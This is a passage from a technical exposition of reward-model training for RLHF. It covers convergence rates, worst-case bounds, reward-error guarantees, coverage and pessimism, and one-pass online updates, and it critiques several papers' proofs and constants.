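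The proof in the paper's Appendix D also has problems. It first bounds both the length of the loss's gradients and its curvature by 2exp(2F). These bounds are correct but very loose, because the proof replaces logistic factors that never exceed 1 with exp(2F). The direct bounds are 2 for the gradient and 1 for the curvature. At F = 5, 2exp(2F) is about 44,000, and the prescribed step size is 22,000 times smaller than necessary.

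The proof of the PL condition has a more serious problem. It bounds the squared length of the average gradient below by a positive constant throughout the ball, which is impossible if the ball contains a minimum in its interior, because the gradient is zero there. The proof adds up the squared lengths of the individual gradients and so ignores that they can cancel. In the example of a pair whose first response won nine of ten comparisons, the nine gradients in one direction exactly cancel the tenth at a reward difference of log 9.

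The resulting condition can fail, for example when F = 1 and there are two comparisons, with feature differences (1, 0.001) and (−1, 0.001), and the person preferred the first response both times. At θ = 0 the first components cancel and the gradient is (0, −0.0005), so half its squared length is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The loss there is about 0.0005 above its minimum, which is at θ̂ = (0, 1). With the appendix's PL constant of about 0.0011, the condition would require half the gradient's squared length to be at least 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

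The same example contradicts the theorem's rate. According to the theorem, the squared error should halve at every step when n = 2, up to a constant. But with the prescribed step size, the second parameter grows by 0.000068 per step and takes about 14,800 steps to reach 1. After 100 steps, the squared error has fallen by about 1.4%.

The next step in the proof goes from the PL condition to its proximal form, which projected descent requires. This step relies on the claim that ∇L(θ) is the only subgradient of the loss restricted to the ball (a subgradient generalizes the gradient to functions with kinks or hard limits). The claim is true inside the ball, but on the boundary ∇L(θ) + cθ is also a subgradient for every c ≥ 0, because the constraint can cancel a gradient step that points outwards. The proximal condition uses the shortest subgradient, which may be much shorter than ∇L(θ). In the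 nine-out-of-ten example with a feature difference of length 2 and W = 1, the constrained minimum has a margin of 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(2) − 0.9 ≈ −0.019 there, but the shortest subgradient is zero.

Even if both steps were valid, they would not give a rate of 1 − 1/n. The factor in the proof is 1 − C/(2exp(2F)), where the PL constant C also falls exponentially with F. The theorem's order notation drops these exponentials, but they change the number of steps required because they multiply 1/n inside a power of t. If the shortest feature difference has length 1, the proof's factor implies about 1.6 billion passes for the hundredfold reduction at F = 1 and about 10²³ at F = 5.

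The distance argument above avoids the PL condition and its proximal form. It gives a squared error of at most 4W²(1 − κλ)^(2t). With λ = 0.01, this bound falls a hundredfold every 2,200 passes for W = 1 and every 5.1 million passes for W = 5. The number of comparisons, n, does not appear directly in the bound. As more comparisons arrive from the same source, Σ stabilizes and λ stays roughly constant, so convergence generally need not slow in proportion to n. A factor of 1/n arises when each comparison concerns its own direction, because each direction then receives 1/n of the data.

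### How much the worst case allows

The exponential in 1/κ cannot in general be replaced with a polynomial in the radius, as researchers had hoped for some time. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) proved this in *Logistic Regression*. For any algorithm that sees T independent samples and returns a parameter vector within the ball, some distribution of samples forces an expected excess loss of order √(W/T), as long as T is not exponentially large in the radius. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent already achieves this rate up to a factor of √W. The logistic loss therefore has no better worst-case dependence on T in this range than a loss with kinks, such as the hinge loss.

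Their construction needs only two features, and we can restate it in terms of comparisons:

1. In most comparisons, people choose the response with slightly more of the second feature. This pushes the second parameter close to the edge of the ball.
2. In a small share of comparisons, of order 1/W, people choose a response with much less of the second feature. The fitted model considers these choices almost impossible.
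3. Half of these surprising choices, plus or minus a small ε, go to the response with more of the first feature, and the rest to the response with less of it. The sign of the imbalance decides whether the first parameter should be positive or negative, and the wrong sign costs at least ε/20 in loss.

Detecting the imbalance takes on the order of W/ε² samples, just as detecting a slightly biased coin does. Curvature does not help, because the loss is nearly linear where the model is confidently wrong.

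With a single feature, Hazan and colleagues find a rate of T^(−2/3) instead, and give an algorithm that attains it. For two or more features, their proof yields an explicit lower bound of (1/1300)√(2W/T), but its conditions on ε are compatible only when W is at least about 12. For W = 20, the bound applies from about 25,000 to 8.6 billion samples. At 25,000 samples it is 0.00003, whereas the upper bound 2W/√T is 0.25. The theorem is strong evidence about how the error scales with T, but gives little information about its size in a particular run.

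The bound also applies to stochastic training on a fixed dataset if the dataset contains comparisons in these proportions and the algorithm has access only to the comparisons it samples. It does not apply to a method that computes full gradients, since every step uses the whole dataset.

The construction also violates the Bradley–Terry model, because no linear reward would make people always favour the second feature when the difference is small and always reject it when the difference is large. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out that the lower bound relies on this kind of misspecification, and that the parameter length has a very different effect when the model is correct. Whether real comparisons resemble the construction is an empirical question. Annotators do sometimes reject a response that the model rates far higher, but the proof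 works only if these reversals determine the sign of a parameter.

### Curvature near the minimum

The constant κ is the curvature of a comparison with the largest margin the ball allows, and typical comparisons may have far more. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.8, the comparison's weight in the Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is about 3,500 times κ at W = 5.

Bach (2013), in *Adaptivity of Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent to Local Strong Convexity*, shows that averaged stochastic gradient descent can benefit from this. His bound depends on μ*, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum, and contains no exponential in the radius. The proof relies on self-concordance, a limit on how quickly curvature can change. For the logistic loss f of one comparison, differentiating the curvature gives

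f‴(m) = f″(m)(1 − 2σ(m)), so |f‴(m)| ≤ f″(m).

Changing a margin by *a* therefore reduces the curvature by a factor of at most exp(*a*). If every margin is within 1 of its value at the minimum, the Hessian is at least 37% as large as it is at the minimum. Bach uses this to show that a small gradient implies a small loss gap, as it would if the loss had curvature μ* everywhere.

The algorithm uses each of N comparisons once, with a constant step size proportional to 1/√N and no projection. Its expected gap is always of order 1/√N and improves to order 4/(μ*N) when μ* exceeds 4/√N. The 4 arises because feature differences have length at most 2. The step size can be set without knowing μ*, whereas the earlier step sizes, 2/(μ(t + 1)), require a developer to estimate μ before training.

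This freedom loosens the general bound. With Bach's step size of 1/(8√N) and ‖θ̂‖ = 5, the bound is about 100/√N, ten times the bound for the step size tuned to W = 5. The faster rate also does not apply to every dataset. The Hessian's eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so with 4,096 informative directions μ* is at most 1/4,096. The condition then requires at least 268 million comparisons, whereas for a reward with ten features it could hold after 1,600. The theorem also assumes that a finite minimum exists, which excludes separable data.

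Bach's result is consistent with the lower bound of Hazan and colleagues. At the minimum of their construction, the surprising comparisons contribute almost no curvature, so μ* is exponentially small along the direction that determines the loss. Bach's result helps when the fitted model is rarely both confident and wrong. A developer with a small output layer can check this by computing the Hessian after training.

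### Predictors outside the linear class

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoid the lower bound by dropping the requirement that the algorithm return a single parameter vector. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over all θ in the ball, giving more weight to those with lower total loss so far. It predicts a new comparison by averaging the probabilities that these models assign to each outcome, which amounts to Bayesian model averaging.

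The method works because the logistic loss is mixable. For each model, exp(−loss) is the probability it gives to the actual outcome, and the combined prediction assigns the average of these probabilities. The losses therefore telescope over a sequence of comparisons, and the total excess loss over the best linear reward is of order d log(Wn), where d is the number of features. The excess per comparison is of order d log(Wn)/n, so it depends only logarithmically on the radius W.

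For training reward models, this reply has three weaknesses. The first is that Foster and colleagues do not consider their algorithm practical, although it runs in polynomial time. A later method, in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020), instead refits the parameters for each prediction after adding both possible outcomes of the new comparison to the data. Adding both outcomes guards against confidently wrong predictions, where curvature is smallest.

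The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. With 4,096 features, T = 50,000 comparisons and W = 5, the explicit bound of Foster and colleagues averages about 2 per comparison, nearly three times log 2. With the same W and T, the bound 2W/√T is 0.045.

Finally, the averaged predictions need not correspond to any reward. Suppose one model assigns rewards 3, 0 and −3 to responses A, B and C, another assigns 0 to all three, and both have equal weight. The averaged probability that A beats B is 0.726, as is the probability that B beats C, and each corresponds to a reward difference of 0.98. A's reward should then exceed C's by 1.95, but the averaged probability that A beats C is 0.749, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.09. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so it cannot use these predictions directly.

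### Scores for a fixed set of items

The geometric rates are much more useful when there are no features and each item simply has its own score, as in ranking chess players or comparing a fixed set of language models. Zermelo published an algorithm for this problem in 1929. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times item i beat item j, each round replaces the strength pᵢ with

pᵢ ← (total wins of i) / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

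This is a minorize-maximize (MM) algorithm. Each round replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that never exceeds it and equals it at the current strengths, then maximizes that function, so the likelihood never falls. For the pair with nine wins in ten, starting from strengths of 1, the first round gives new strengths of 9/(10/2) = 1.8 and 1/(10/2) = 0.2. Their ratio is 9, so the algorithm finds the maximum-likelihood reward difference, log 9, in one round.

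With more items, convergence depends on which items people compared. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, prove that gradient descent and the MM algorithm both converge geometrically, at rates that differ only by constant factors. Reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of

(D/a) log(1/ε)

rounds. Here D is the largest number of comparisons involving any one item, and a is the algebraic connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the items together. This matches the general argument, because the feature difference for items i and j has a 1 in position i and a −1 in position j. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ is then a/n, and the curvature of the loss is at most D/(2n), so the number of comparisons cancels from their ratio. The hidden constant still grows with the range of the scores, for the same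 reason that 1/κ does.

D/a is 0.99 if people compare every pair among 100 items equally often, but about 2,000 if they only compare neighbours in a chain. A typical reward-modelling dataset is worse than a chain, because people never compare responses to different prompts and the items fall into thousands of separate groups. Shared features allow comparisons on one prompt to inform rewards on another.

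Adding a prior can slow the algorithm down. With a gamma prior on the strengths with rate parameter β, Vojnovic and colleagues find that the number of rounds is of order (D/β + 1) log(1/ε). This number grows without limit as β approaches zero, although the algorithm may be fast without a prior. The likelihood does not change when all scores shift together, so only the prior moves the shift towards its best value, and a weak prior does so slowly. Rescaling the strengths after each round removes the problem, and the factor becomes the smaller of D/a and D/β.

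Newman proposed a family of updates with a parameter α, in which α = 1 gives Zermelo's algorithm and α = 0 is often much faster in experiments. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, find that the speed depends on the order of the updates as well as on α. If one item beats another nine times out of ten, the update with α = 0 sets p₁ to 9p₂ and p₂ to p₁/9. Starting from (1, 1), updating both at once gives (9, 1/9) and then (1, 1) again, so the ratio p₁/p₂ alternates forever between 81 and 1. Updating p₁ first and then using its new value to update p₂ gives (9, 1), which is correct. They prove that sequential updates always converge once they are close enough to the solution, while simultaneous updates can fail to converge when α is below 1. They prove that α = 0 is the fastest choice only when the win counts equal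 their expected values under the Bradley–Terry model, the items form two groups with every comparison between the groups, and the update order is suitable.

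## From a small loss gap to an accurate reward

Reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so a bound on the loss matters only if it also limits how wrong the rewards are. The logistic loss is nearly flat where a model is confident, so two models can have almost the same loss but assign very different rewards.

Suppose a dataset contains only one pair of responses, with a feature difference of length 2, and the first response won every comparison. With a radius of W = 5, the maximum-likelihood model gives the first response a reward 10 higher than the second, the largest difference the radius allows. A model with a reward difference of 4.6 has a loss only 0.01 higher. The two models give the first response a 0.99995 and a 0.99 probability of winning, respectively, but their reward differences are 5.4 apart.

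### Converting the loss gap

Let ε = L(θ) − L(θ̂) be the optimization gap of some θ within the radius. The curvature of the loss gives

L(θ) ≥ L(θ̂) + ∇L(θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂) + (κ/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂).

The middle term cannot be negative. If it were, a small move from θ̂ towards θ would stay inside the ball and lower the loss, and θ̂ would not be the minimum. Dropping the term leaves

‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ √(2ε/κ),

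where ‖v‖_Σ stands for √(vᵀΣv), which is again a root-mean-square (RMS) error over the compared pairs.

For ε = 0.01 and W = 1, the bound is about 0.44, while the largest possible error is 4. For W = 5, the bound is about 21. Two parameter vectors in the ball of radius 5 are at most 10 apart and feature differences have length at most 2, so the error cannot exceed 20 and the bound gives no information.

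To guarantee an RMS error of at most 0.1, the gap ε must fall to κ/200. Under the basic rate this takes 4W²/ε² steps, or about 1.5 × 10⁷ for W = 1 and 1.9 × 10¹⁵ for W = 5. The 1/T rate helps when there are few features. For W = 1, it takes about 36,000 steps if all feature differences have length 2 and lie along one line, but at least 150 million if they spread over 4,096 directions.

Predicted probabilities are much easier to get right than rewards. The loss f of one comparison is convex with curvature at most 1/4, and every such function satisfies

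f(b) ≥ f(a) + f′(a)(b − a) + 2(f′(b) − f′(a))².

Since f′(m) = σ(m) − 1, a difference in slope equals the difference in predicted probability. If we average over the dataset and drop the same nonnegative term as before, we find that the RMS difference in predicted probabilities is at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.07, regardless of the radius. With W = 5, the basic rate guarantees an RMS difference of at most 0.1 after 250,000 steps.

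A small loss gap also gives a tighter bound on the reward error if the maximum-likelihood reward makes no extreme predictions. Bach's limit on how quickly the curvature can change implies that shifting a margin by *a* raises the loss above its tangent by at least w(|a| − 1 + exp(−|a|)), where w is the curvature of that comparison's loss at θ̂. If the maximum-likelihood reward gives every recorded preference a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, w is at least 0.09. With a gap of 0.01, the mean absolute error in the reward differences is then at most 0.51, whatever the radius. Pairs on which nearly all annotators agree violate this condition, as in the example of the response that always won.

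### The error from finitely many comparisons

Zhu and colleagues bound the statistical error under the assumption that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward whose parameters θ* lie within the radius. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λW²).

Here C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The term λ deals with directions that the comparisons do not cover, and it can be zero if they cover every direction. The argument for λ = 0 has three steps:

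1. Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*). With Δ = θ̂ − θ*, the curvature of the loss then gives (κ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ² ≤ −∇L(θ*)ᵀΔ. (The paper omits the factor ½, which affects only C.)
2. The gradient at the true parameters consists entirely of noise. Each comparison contributes its feature difference multiplied by the gap between the actual outcome and its true probability, and this gap averages zero.
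3. The outcome of one comparison has variance at most 1/4. The squared length of the gradient, weighted by Σ⁻¹, therefore averages at most d/(4n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖Δ‖_Σ is at most 2/κ times the weighted length.

These steps give an explicit version of the bound, in which the RMS statistical error is at most √(d/n)/κ, with the mean taken over datasets as well as pairs. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, the bound is 2.7 for W = 1 and more than 6,000 for W = 5. Reducing the bound to 0.1 for W = 1 would take 37 million comparisons.

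These figures are pessimistic because they use κ for every comparison. With a curvature of 0.16, which is the value at a predicted probability of 0.8, the usual large-sample approximation to the error is √(d/(0.16n)), or about 0.7.

Here n should be the number of independent judgements. Annotators sometimes rank K responses to a prompt, and developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this procedure, where n is the number of rankings rather than comparisons. If annotators rank nine responses at a time, 50,000 comparisons come from only about 1,400 rankings.

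For a partly trained model, the triangle inequality combines the two errors:

‖θ̄ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ √(2ε/κ) + ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ.

Zhu and colleagues mention an additive ε for an approximate minimizer. This term belongs in the inequality of step 1. Solving that inequality for ‖Δ‖_Σ turns ε into √(2ε/κ), which is far larger than ε when the gap is small.

### Choosing the number of steps

Reducing the optimization error far below the statistical error brings little benefit, so a developer can use the statistical error to decide when to stop training. The two errors are best compared in units of loss. Balancing the two bounds on reward error instead would allow a loss gap of d/(2κn), which is 0.39 for W = 1 in the example above. The basic bound guarantees that gap after 27 steps, a small number that mostly reflects how loose the statistical bound is.

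In large samples, the maximum-likelihood reward's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by about d/(2n). To see why, let H be the Hessian of the loss at θ*. Near θ* the loss is approximately quadratic, so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(θ*), and the excess loss is about

½∇L(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(θ*).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the covariance of ∇L(θ*) is H/n, so the curvature cancels and each of the d directions contributes 1/(2n) to the loss gap on average. The parameters have larger errors in flat directions, but an error of a given size raises the loss less there.

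With 50,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, d/(2n) is about 0.041. For W = 5, the basic bound 2W/√T falls to this value after about 60,000 steps, or 1.2 passes over the data.

The statistical part of this figure assumes independent comparisons, a correct Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, true parameters inside the ball, and comparisons that cover all 4,096 directions. It also requires n to be large relative to d, and 12 comparisons per feature is not many for this approximation. The optimization part concerns the expected gap of the averaged iterate, with a tuned step size and sampling with replacement. The bound for reshuffled data would need 240,000 steps, or 4.8 passes, and the 99% guarantee for a single run would need 3 million steps, or 60 passes. These are all worst-case bounds, so a real run may reach a gap of 0.041 much sooner.

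In general, the calculation gives 16W²n/d² passes. Ten times as many comparisons would require 12 passes instead of 1.2, because the statistical loss falls like 1/n while the optimization bound falls only like 1/√T. With 100 features and 50,000 comparisons, the formula gives 2,000 passes. When the formula gives this many passes, the methods that exploit curvature are a better choice than more steps at the basic rate.

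### One pass or several

The optimization gap is measured on the comparisons in the dataset, but a developer also wants the model to predict new ones. Let L_new(θ) be the expected loss on a new comparison from the same source.

During a single pass, each comparison is new when training reaches it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇L_new and the derivation of the basic bound applies directly to L_new. After the pass, the expected value of L_new(θ̄) exceeds the lowest value within the radius by at most 2W/√n, which is 0.045 for W = 5 and n = 50,000. There is no separate statistical error to add. The bound does not depend on the number of features or require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. Processing the comparisons in order causes no bias if they are independent draws.

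In a second pass over the dataset, the parameters already depend on the comparisons being reused, so the gradients on those comparisons are no longer unbiased estimates of ∇L_new. The optimization bound then applies only to the loss on the dataset, and extending it to new comparisons requires a second argument.

Uniform convergence is one such argument. It bounds the largest amount by which L_new exceeds L anywhere in the ball, so it applies to whatever parameters training produces. A standard calculation for linear functions shows that this amount is at most 4W/√n on average, which brings the total bound to 4W/√n + 2W/√T.

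Algorithmic stability instead asks how much the trained model would change if someone replaced one comparison. Run training twice with the same random draws, on two datasets that differ in one comparison:

1. A draw hits the changed comparison with probability 1/n, and then pushes the two runs apart by at most 4η.
2. All other draws leave the distance between the runs unchanged or reduce it, as in the proof for shuffled data.
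3. After t steps the expected distance is therefore at most 4ηt/n. For the averaged iterate, this changes the expected loss on any comparison by at most 4ηT/n, which also bounds the expected difference between L_new and L.

Adding 4ηT/n to the optimization bound W²/(2ηT) + 2η and choosing the step size η that minimizes the sum gives 2W√(1/T + 2/n). The table shows all three bounds on the excess loss on new comparisons, with W = 5 and n = 50,000.

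| Steps | Using each comparison once | Uniform convergence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | does not apply | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| 500,000 | does not apply | 0.104 | 0.065 |

The bounds for repeated passes never fall below the bound for one pass, so they give no reason to expect a second pass to improve the model. They are only upper bounds, so they don't show that it makes the model worse either. The stability bound also requires a smaller step size. For ten passes, the best step size is about a fifth of W/(2√T). With a step size of W/(2√T), the bound would be 0.156 after ten passes and would keep growing with further training.

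### Coverage

So far, the reward error has been an average over the compared pairs. A policy may have to choose between responses that differ in other ways. For a pair with feature difference v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|vᵀ(θ − θ*)| ≤ √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) · ‖θ − θ*‖_Σ.

The factor √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures coverage and is large when few comparisons tested the direction v. Suppose only 1% of the comparisons involve a certain feature, each with a difference of length 2. The factor for such a pair is 10, so an RMS error of 0.1 across all comparisons allows an error of 1 on that pair. If no comparison involves the feature, only the radius limits the error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers who can collect more data should ask about the pairs with the largest factor.

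Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They argue that recovering the reward parameters requires coverage that high-dimensional data rarely provide, and that the usual analyses leave out the reinforcement learning stage by treating it as exact maximization. The first point is right about the parameters themselves, but the bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ holds for any dataset because this measure excludes errors in directions the comparisons do not cover. Coverage becomes necessary only when a policy relies on rewards in those directions.

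Li and colleagues instead bound the policy's shortfall, for an objective that penalizes moving away from a reference policy. They assume bounded features and a linear true reward. Their main assumption is a weaker form of coverage, in which every feature vector lies within a distance of order 1/n of the subspace spanned by the n training prompts. The shortfall is then at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, for a policy at a stationary point of the training objective. After T steps of stochastic gradient ascent, the bound is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), so the two terms match after about n⁴ steps, or 6 × 10¹⁸ for 50,000 prompts. More steps also improve stability in their analysis, whereas more steps worsen it for nonconvex losses in a 2016 result they cite by Hardt and co-authors.

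In these results, n counts prompts and the analysis assumes the true rewards are available, so they do not replace a bound on reward-model error. The problem is much easier without noise from human choices. Li and colleagues show that if the prompts cover all directions, a finite number of them identifies the true parameters exactly, with high probability.

They call the 1/√n bound dimension-free, but its constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of a feature covariance. If features of length at most 1 spread over r directions, this eigenvalue is at most 1/r, so its inverse is at least r and the bound still depends on the number of directions. With 4,096 directions, 50,000 prompts and a limit of 5 on the length of the true parameters, the stability term alone exceeds 100, while their setup limits the penalized reward to 45. Their simulations, in 24 and 32 dimensions,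 did follow the predicted 1/√n rate.

### Why an accurate reward can still produce a bad policy

A policy that maximizes the estimated reward looks for responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because of an error. The four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how this happens:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
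| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. B is worse than C but wins that single comparison with a probability of about 0.27. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first parameter is positive instead of −1, because this comparison is the only evidence about that parameter. The policy then picks A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. The average loss is thus at least 0.26 for any n, which exceeds the 0.1 in the theorem.

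The reward model still looks accurate on the dataset. The first parameter affects only one comparison, and the example's radius of 2 limits the parameter's error to 3. With n = 10,000, that error adds at most 0.03 to the RMS error.

Pessimism fixes this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the responses a policy chooses, the pessimistic method picks the policy that maximizes

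θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − b√((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)).

Here b is the bound on the statistical error and v is a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The expression is the lowest value, relative to v, that the policy could have under any parameters within b of the estimate. In the example, with v = 0 and n = 10,000, the square root is about 1 for D and about 100 for A and B. As n grows, b shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty for D disappears, but the penalty for A and B remains because their square root grows like √n.

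Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy loses at most about 2b times the coverage factor of the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy does, not every response whose score might be too high. They also prove that every method needs coverage. Among problems with a coverage factor of at most Λ, every method loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem.

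Pessimism requires a larger penalty when training is incomplete. If the reward model has an optimization gap of ε, the penalty must use b + √(2ε/κ), or the true parameters may fall outside the range it covers. With W = 5 and ε = 0.01, this adds 21 to b, which is more than the largest possible error.

The penalty is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this second penalty in the objective, the plain maximum-likelihood reward is enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward model gives each response at most exp(η) times its probability under the reference policy, where a larger η means a weaker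 penalty. This limits how much a mistaken score can raise the probability of a rare response.

Their theorem still requires coverage. It assumes a finite set of N candidate rewards that includes the true one, and it requires

6η exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons to come within ε of the best penalized reward. In this formula ε is the shortfall of the policy, and C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the reference policy and its frequency in the data. If the reference policy sometimes gives a response that the data never include, such as D in the example, C is infinite and the theorem says nothing. In the best case C is 1. With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the theorem then asks for about 220,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 3.3 billion for η = 5. A larger ε would mean little for η = 1, since the reference policy is already within 0.125 of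 the best before any training.

Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic. Chen and colleagues describe value-incentivized preference optimization, which, when training on a fixed dataset, adds a penalty to the logistic loss proportional to how much a reward's best policy would gain over a chosen baseline policy. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the penalty favors the one with the smallest gain. The baseline is needed because the comparisons do not determine the overall level of rewards for a prompt. The method needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, but the guarantee Chen and colleagues state covers the online version, which instead favors rewards with larger gains to encourage exploration.

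## Training on comparisons as they arrive

Developers often collect comparisons in rounds, using the current model to generate the next responses or choose which pairs people judge. Later comparisons can therefore depend on earlier labels. Training may use each comparison only once, as it arrives.

Part of the basic derivation survives this change. Let ℓₜ be the logistic loss on the comparison that arrives at step t. The distance inequality for a single gradient step holds for any comparison, however a developer chose it. With the step size W/(2√T), adding up the inequalities gives, for every θ within the radius,

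(1/T) Σₜ [ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(θ)] ≤ 2W/√T.

In online learning, the sum on the left, before division by T, is called the regret. It compares predictions made before each label was known with those of the best fixed reward in hindsight. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the comparisons.

Low regret does not make the rewards accurate, though, because training still learns nothing about directions that the comparisons do not cover.

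### A one-pass update with a local norm

To keep the rewards accurate throughout, a developer could refit the maximum-likelihood reward after every new comparison, but each refit takes longer than the last. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, propose an update that uses each comparison once and then discards it. (They later renamed the paper *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*.)

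Their method replaces the total loss on past comparisons with a quadratic function centred at the current parameters. Its curvature matrix is

Aₜ = αI + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the comparisons before step t. The weight wᵢ is the curvature of the logistic loss on comparison i, computed just after the model trained on it, and α > 0 keeps the matrix invertible. For the new comparison, the method uses a second-order approximation of the loss around θₜ. If w is its curvature there, the update is

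θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(Aₜ + ηwzₜzₜᵀ)⁻¹gₜ,

followed by a projection into the ball that measures distance with the same matrix. This is a form of online mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by allowing other measures of distance. The measure here, √(vᵀAₜv), is called a local norm because it depends on the curvature near the current parameters.

Suppose one feature differs by 2 in 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons, another differs by 2 in the remaining 100, and the curvature is 0.16 in every comparison. With α = 1, the accumulated curvature is about 6,337 in the first direction and 65 in the second. If the gradient is equal in both directions, the rare feature's parameter therefore moves almost 100 times as far as the common one's, whereas a plain gradient step would move both equally. The steps in each direction shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the data seen in that direction, and the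 developer does not have to estimate μ.

The time and memory per step do not grow with the number of past comparisons, but they grow with the number of features. Updating the inverse matrix takes on the order of d² operations, or about 16.8 million for d = 4,096. A plain gradient step involves 4,096 numbers, so one exact update takes about as much computation as a pass over 4,096 comparisons. If a developer instead refits after every 1,000 arrivals and each refit takes one pass, 50,000 comparisons require about 1.3 million gradients, while the one-pass method requires the equivalent of 205 million. The one-pass method therefore saves the most computing time when the reward must be up to date after every comparison or when there are few features.

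The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, all estimates satisfy

‖θₜ − θ*‖_{Aₜ} ≤ C√d·(log(t/δ))²

at the same time, for some constant C. Since every wᵢ is at least κ, the RMS error in the reward differences after n comparisons is of order √(d/(κn)), up to logarithms. The bound of Zhu and colleagues for the maximum-likelihood reward is larger by a factor of 1/√κ, which is 3.1 for W = 1 and 148 for W = 5. This does not mean that the one-pass estimate is more accurate than a refit. In large samples, the error of the maximum-likelihood reward is about √d in the corresponding norm, also without κ, so the improvement comes from a better way of measuring the error.

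### Why the proof needs a forecast

The proof expresses the error in terms of the sum of ℓᵢ(θ*) − ℓᵢ(θᵢ₊₁) over all comparisons so far. The usual concentration inequalities do not apply because θᵢ₊₁ depends on the label of comparison i. Li, Qian and colleagues therefore introduce a forecast made before the label is known. It averages the predictions of models drawn from a normal distribution around θᵢ.

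The true parameters θ* are unlikely to have a much higher total loss than such forecasts. Let q be the forecast probability of the observed label and p its true probability. The expected value of q/p is 1 for any forecast, so the running product of these ratios is a martingale, and with probability at least 1 − δ it never exceeds 1/δ. When this holds, the total loss of θ* exceeds that of the forecasts by at most log(1/δ). The difference in total loss between the forecasts and θᵢ₊₁ is of order d log t, plus a term that the quadratic part of the update cancels.

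The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be useful on a typical dataset. The theorem sets η = 1 + W + ½log 2 and α = 84√2·η(d + W), which makes α about 1.1 million for W = 1 and d = 4,096. With δ = 0.01 and 50,000 comparisons, the constants in the appendix give an RMS error bound of about 206, although the error cannot exceed 4. The appendix bounds the first difference less tightly than log(1/δ), but even using log(1/δ) would give a bound of about 30. These settings also make training extremely slow, because 50,000 updates could move the parameters at most 0.21 in total.

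### What the experiments tested

In the experiments, Li, Qian and colleagues used a damping term α of at most 0.8 instead of one in the millions. They approximated the accumulated matrix with the curvature of the current loss instead of storing it, and solved for the update with three conjugate gradient steps. For a single comparison with fixed features, (wzzᵀ + αI)⁻¹z is a multiple of z, so the step differs from a plain gradient step only in length. With a batch of eight, the direction can change only within the span of the eight feature differences. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the method in the theorem.

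The experiments used reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4's ratings determine the preferred response. With 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss faster than maximum likelihood estimation with stochastic gradient descent. The difference was smaller when both methods used the Adam optimizer.

With 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method was slightly less accurate than maximum likelihood but took less than a third of the time. On the Llama model, it reached 68.97% accuracy in 1,456 seconds, while maximum likelihood reached 69.51% in 4,876 seconds. On Qwen, the one-pass method reached 66.80% in 1,312 seconds and maximum likelihood 67.36% in 4,653 seconds. The accuracy differences are about as large as the reported variation of 0.5 to 0.6 points.

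The paper also reports that 1/κ was 172 ± 85 during training. A value of 172 corresponds to a margin of about 5.1, or a predicted probability of 0.994. At that value, the theoretical improvement of 1/√κ is about 13-fold.

### Elo ratings as stochastic gradient descent

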